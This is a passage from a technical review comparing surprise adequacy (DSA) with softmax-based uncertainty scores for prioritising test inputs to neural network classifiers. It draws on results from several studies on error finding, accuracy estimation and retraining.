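*MetaSel* points out that computing APFD over only the selected inputs doesn't solve this problem. For the top four images, the first score's APFD would be 0.63 and the second's 0.38, although the second finds more errors. The paper therefore uses test relative coverage, which divides the number of errors found by the most that could be found within the budget. With four labels, this gives 0.67 for the first score and 1 for the second.

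### Scores that need only the output probabilities

Three simple scores use nothing but the softmax probabilities:

- Softmax confidence is the highest probability. The tester labels the least confident inputs first.
- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The tester starts with the smallest margins.
- DeepGini is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes, and the tester starts with the highest values.

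Margin, confidence and DeepGini can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a digit classifier gives one image a probability of 0.50 for a 4, 0.45 for a 9 and 0.05 for a 7. It gives another image 0.46 for a 3 and 0.06 for each of the other nine digits. The first image is more uncertain by margin (0.05 against 0.40), but the second is more uncertain by confidence (0.46 against 0.50) and by DeepGini (0.76 against 0.55).

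With two classes, all three scores produce the same ranking, since the probability of one class determines that of the other. The least confident inputs have probabilities near 0.5. If the network's probabilities are accurate, about half of its predictions for those inputs are wrong, so a tester who ranks by confidence can't expect to find much more than one error for every two inputs labelled.

### The first comparisons

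Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, compared DSA with softmax entropy and with the uncertainty of a prediction averaged over 10 or 100 runs with random neurons switched off (dropout). They trained digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, an extension of it. They computed DSA with the original formula, but used only the last one or two layers because longer activation vectors took too much time and memory. For the digit classifiers, every measure did far better than a random order, with APFD ranging from 0.88 to 0.948.

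In the same year, *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* found that uncertainty measures correlated with misclassification significantly more strongly than surprise adequacy did. Their correlations were about 0.4 on ordinary images and 0.6 when the set also contained adversarial ones. The highest softmax probability, which the paper describes as overlooked by earlier work, was among the best measures. The paper's version of DSA measures both distances from the test input, so the result applies more to the trust score's ratio than to the original DSA.

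Weiss and Tonella replicated such comparisons in 2022. According to *MetaSel*, they found that DeepGini does not consistently beat plain softmax confidence and that DSA performs better than the other surprise scores.

### Four recent studies and four versions of DSA

The recent studies differ so much in how they used DSA that their results can't simply be averaged.

| Study | Networks | Version of DSA | Inputs labelled |
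|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaSel* | 68 fine-tuned image classifiers | Original, deepest layer | 1% to 10% of 10,000 images |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 classifiers of digits, apps and film reviews, on 22 test sets | Settings in an online repository | 50 to 200 |
| Li and colleagues | 6 image and text classifiers, on 18 test sets | "Per-class" DSA, converted to coverage | Whole ranking |
| *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* | 17 fine-tuned models of program code | Both distances measured from the input | 200 in the main results |

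Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on a smaller set of examples from the setting where people will use it. *MetaSel* took four networks trained on ordinary images and fine-tuned them on 6,000 to 20,000 images with altered brightness, added noise or other corruptions. It then ranked corrupted test images with ten existing methods and a new one.

DSA was the best of the three surprise scores, but it was not the best existing method in any of the 92 combinations of network and budget at medium corruption. Scores based only on the output probabilities came first among the existing methods in six combinations, all on handwritten digits. A method that checks whether separately trained copies of the network agree came first in 43.

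In another 27, the top method was DATIS, which finds an input's nearest training examples and checks how strongly their true labels support the network's prediction. Training neighbours can therefore reveal errors that the output probabilities miss, and DSA's weaker results may come from how it uses those neighbours. The tally records only which method came first, so DSA may have been close behind in some cases.

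The paper's own method did better still, closing 28% to 33% of the gap between the best existing method and a perfect selection, averaged over the cases at each budget. It trains a small extra network to predict errors, partly by comparing the fine-tuned network's outputs with those of the network it came from. That comparison requires the earlier network, whereas DSA uses only the final one.

### When coverage replaces the score

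Li and colleagues report the worst results for DSA. The table gives APFD on clean, corrupted and adversarial data, in that order. Half the inputs in each adversarial set are unaltered. The last column is DuFP, a score Li and colleagues built from ambiguity and atypicality.

| Data | DSA as coverage | Softmax confidence | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.493 / 0.499 / 0.501 | 0.837 / 0.548 / 0.516 | 0.875 / 0.559 / 0.668 |
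| CIFAR-10 | 0.503 / 0.500 / 0.501 | 0.771 / 0.700 / 0.496 | 0.788 / 0.725 / 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.503 / 0.503 / 0.499 | 0.887 / 0.878 / 0.503 | 0.909 / 0.900 / 0.658 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.502 / 0.504 / 0.497 | 0.869 / 0.861 / 0.844 | 0.874 / 0.866 / 0.851 |
| News articles (AGNews) | 0.505 / 0.502 / 0.498 | 0.851 / 0.732 / 0.758 | 0.863 / 0.748 / 0.765 |

DSA is at chance level everywhere, which is surprising given how well it finds unfamiliar images. The likely cause is the way the study turned scores into a ranking. Li and colleagues converted the scores into surprise coverage and repeatedly chose the input that added the most coverage, rather than ranking inputs from highest score to lowest.

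Each input covers only one score interval, so a slightly surprising image adds as much coverage as a very surprising one. Once the strategy has chosen an image from every interval, no other image adds coverage. Unless a further rule puts high scores first, most of the ranking does not depend on surprise. These figures therefore provide good evidence against ranking by surprise coverage, but little evidence about ranking by DSA itself.

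On clean CIFAR-10 images, ranking by the model's confidence gave an APFD of 0.771, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.84. A perfect ranking would have an APFD of 0.90. On the adversarial sets for the three collections of small images, confidence did about as well as a random order. Distance from the training data could add the most in such cases, because an attack can leave a network confident in a wrong answer.

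### The study that favours DSA

Zhang and colleagues recommend DSA for finding errors in classifiers. With budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels (125 on average), DSA found an average of 105.11 errors, compared with 59.14 for DeepGini. It was in the best statistical group on 21 of the 22 test sets, but took more than ten times as long as DeepGini.

The average hides large differences between test sets. The next table shows the number of errors among an average of 125 labelled inputs.

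| Test set | Classes | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smallest network (LeNet-1) | 10 | 68.75 | 45.25 |
| Digits, LeNet-4 | 10 | 62.25 | 78.50 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 10 | 51.25 | 59.75 |
| Half corrupted digits, LeNet-5 | 10 | 76.75 | 115.00 |
| Half digits from another collection, LeNet-5 | 10 | 69.00 | 119.75 |
| Half apps from 2019 | 2 | 46.50 | 125.00 |
| Film reviews, transformer network | 2 | 62.75 | 118.75 |

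On ordinary digits, DSA and DeepGini found about the same number of errors, averaging 61.2 and 60.8 over the three networks. DSA found more when half of the digits were corrupted or came from another collection. Distance from the training data is a better explanation for DSA's success than closeness to class boundaries, which Zhang and colleagues propose. DSA gained most where the inputs were unfamiliar, and DeepGini should detect closeness to class boundaries at least as well.

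The results with two classes are much stranger. About half of the film reviews DeepGini selected were misclassified, as we would expect from a ranking of the least confident predictions. For the transformer network, 95% of the reviews DSA selected were misclassified. Every 2019 app DSA selected was misclassified, at all four budgets. Since each app is either malware or harmless, reversing the network's predictions for those apps would have made them all correct.

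That is possible if the activation vectors contain evidence that the output layer doesn't use. But the original formula never measures how close an input is to the other class, so it is hard to see how DSA could use such evidence so well. The same pattern would appear if a program searched for the reference point in the test input's true class instead of its predicted class, which a tester without labels can't do. Fifteen of the 22 test sets have two classes, so the overall average depends heavily on these results. Someone should repeat the two-class experiments before testers rely on them.

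### Program code

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* tested language models fine-tuned for clone detection (telling whether two pieces of code do the same thing), vulnerability detection (telling whether a piece of code has a security flaw), and technical debt detection (finding code that its developers have admitted needs more work).

Most of the selection methods in this study draw inputs at random, giving higher-scoring inputs a better chance, so the same sample can also be used to estimate the model's accuracy. The table shows the median number of errors in 200 inputs selected by one such method, RHC sampling, which never selects the same input twice. The rows differ only in the score used and in random variation from the sampling.

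| Score | Clone detection | Technical debt | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.6 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 83.4 | 101.9 | 92.1 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 101.8 | 93.9 |
| DeepGini | 84.5 | 102.4 | 92.4 |
| DSA, measured from the input | 96.8 | 119.0 | 68.5 |

DSA found the most errors in two of the tasks, but in vulnerability detection it did worse than random choice. Low model accuracy doesn't explain the poor result, because the technical debt models, where DSA had its clearest lead, had similar accuracy (42% to 75%, compared with 46% to 69% for the vulnerability models).

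DSA's results also varied more in clone detection, where the middle half spanned 78 errors, compared with 8 for the margin. A tester with a single model could therefore do much better or worse than the median. Across all tasks, models and budgets, margin and confidence had the best average ranks for finding errors, with DSA close behind. According to the study's summary, DeepSample, an earlier comparison on image classifiers, ranked confidence first, DSA second and likelihood-based surprise third.

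### Two measurements instead of one ratio

DuFP is the most direct test of whether closeness to a rival class and distance from the predicted class work better as separate measurements. Li and colleagues take the logarithm of each score, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and then combine the two.

We can apply this to the six-point example with the default weights of 0.8 and 0.2, using only the nearest neighbour and not rescaling the vectors. Ambiguity then depends on a/o, and atypicality depends on a.

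| Input | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, between the classes | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.625 |
| s, far from both | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 |
| r, on the far side of its class | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.625 |
| p, close to its class | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.125 |
| w, misclassified | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 |

The combined score puts both q and s near the top and r well below them, but w still comes last.

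In Li and colleagues' experiments, DuFP had the highest APFD on 14 of the 18 test sets and the second highest on the other four. It beat softmax confidence on all 18, by 0.005 to 0.049 on clean data and by about 0.15 on the adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. As the weight of atypicality increased from 0 to 1, APFD typically rose and then fell, so a mixture of ambiguity and atypicality did better than either alone, with ambiguity contributing more than atypicality.

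This supports combining the two properties, but it isn't a fair comparison with DSA's ratio. DuFP also divides each vector by its length, uses a more distant neighbour and groups training examples by their true labels. The same study used the coverage version of DSA, which effectively discards the ranking. A fair test would rank the same inputs by a/b, by a/o and by the mixture, using the same layer and neighbours.

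### Estimating accuracy and retraining

A tester may also want to estimate how often the network is wrong. A method that finds errors well gives a poor estimate if the tester treats accuracy on the selected inputs as the network's overall accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy on DSA's selected inputs differed from the true accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points, the largest gap among the 15 methods, while random selection was off by 2 points. The gap is so large because DSA selected almost only inputs that the network got wrong.

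DSA can still help if the tester uses it to divide the inputs into groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs have low scores and 100 have high ones, and the tester labels 20 chosen at random from each group. If the model got one of the low-scoring inputs and ten of the high-scoring ones wrong, the estimated error rate, weighted by group size, is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. Pooling the 40 labels without weighting would give 27.5%.

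*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* tested more elaborate versions of this idea on the code models. One method spreads the groups as widely as possible over the range of scores. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of that method's accuracy estimates with 200 labels.

| Basis for the groups | Clone detection | Technical debt | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
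| None (random choice) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| DSA, measured from the input | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

DSA clearly beat confidence only for technical debt. Across all budgets, likelihood-based and Mahalanobis surprise were the best scores for this purpose.

For retraining, the evidence against DSA is more consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepGini's selections raised accuracy by an average of 3.59 points, while DSA's lowered it slightly. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, the best uncertainty measures produced up to 80% more improvement than random selection and surprise adequacy on one image collection, and up to 29% more on another. Finding many errors doesn't guarantee useful training data, since the errors may be very similar or too unusual to improve the network much on ordinary inputs.

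### Surprise as a way to vary the tests

Defenders of surprise adequacy can reply that these comparisons test only part of its purpose. Kim and colleagues wanted a test set to cover a range of surprise, from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. Byun and colleagues likewise describe the aim as finding diverse and representative behaviour, though they then use the score to rank inputs by how likely the model is to get them wrong. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* calls surprise and uncertainty complementary and suggests that surprise suits networks that are not yet well trained.

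Spreading the tests over the range of DSA makes a sample more representative but does not help it find more errors. In the code-model study, the method with widely spread groups gave better accuracy estimates than random choice but found no more errors: 39.8, 79.7 and 76.9 in the three tasks, compared with 40.6, 79.8 and 77.0 for random choice. Li and colleagues' chance-level results for surprise coverage fit this pattern.

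A varied test set might still reveal more kinds of error, which APFD can't show because it counts every misclassified input equally. Zhang and colleagues tried to count the kinds by grouping misclassified inputs with similar features into clusters. To check whether the errors in a cluster share a cause, they retrained networks on most of one cluster. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 points on the rest of that cluster, depending on the data, but by only 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

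The inputs with the highest DSA contained errors from an average of 10.2 clusters, compared with 6.9 for DeepGini, which seems to favour the defenders. But DSA also found many more errors, and they were not always varied. For one film review network, its 123 errors fell into just 2 clusters. A method that mixes uncertain familiar inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found only 34.5 errors there, but from 7.5 clusters. At least one of the cluster counts is wrong, because random selection is listed as finding 4.25 clusters from an average of 0.25 errors for one malware network.
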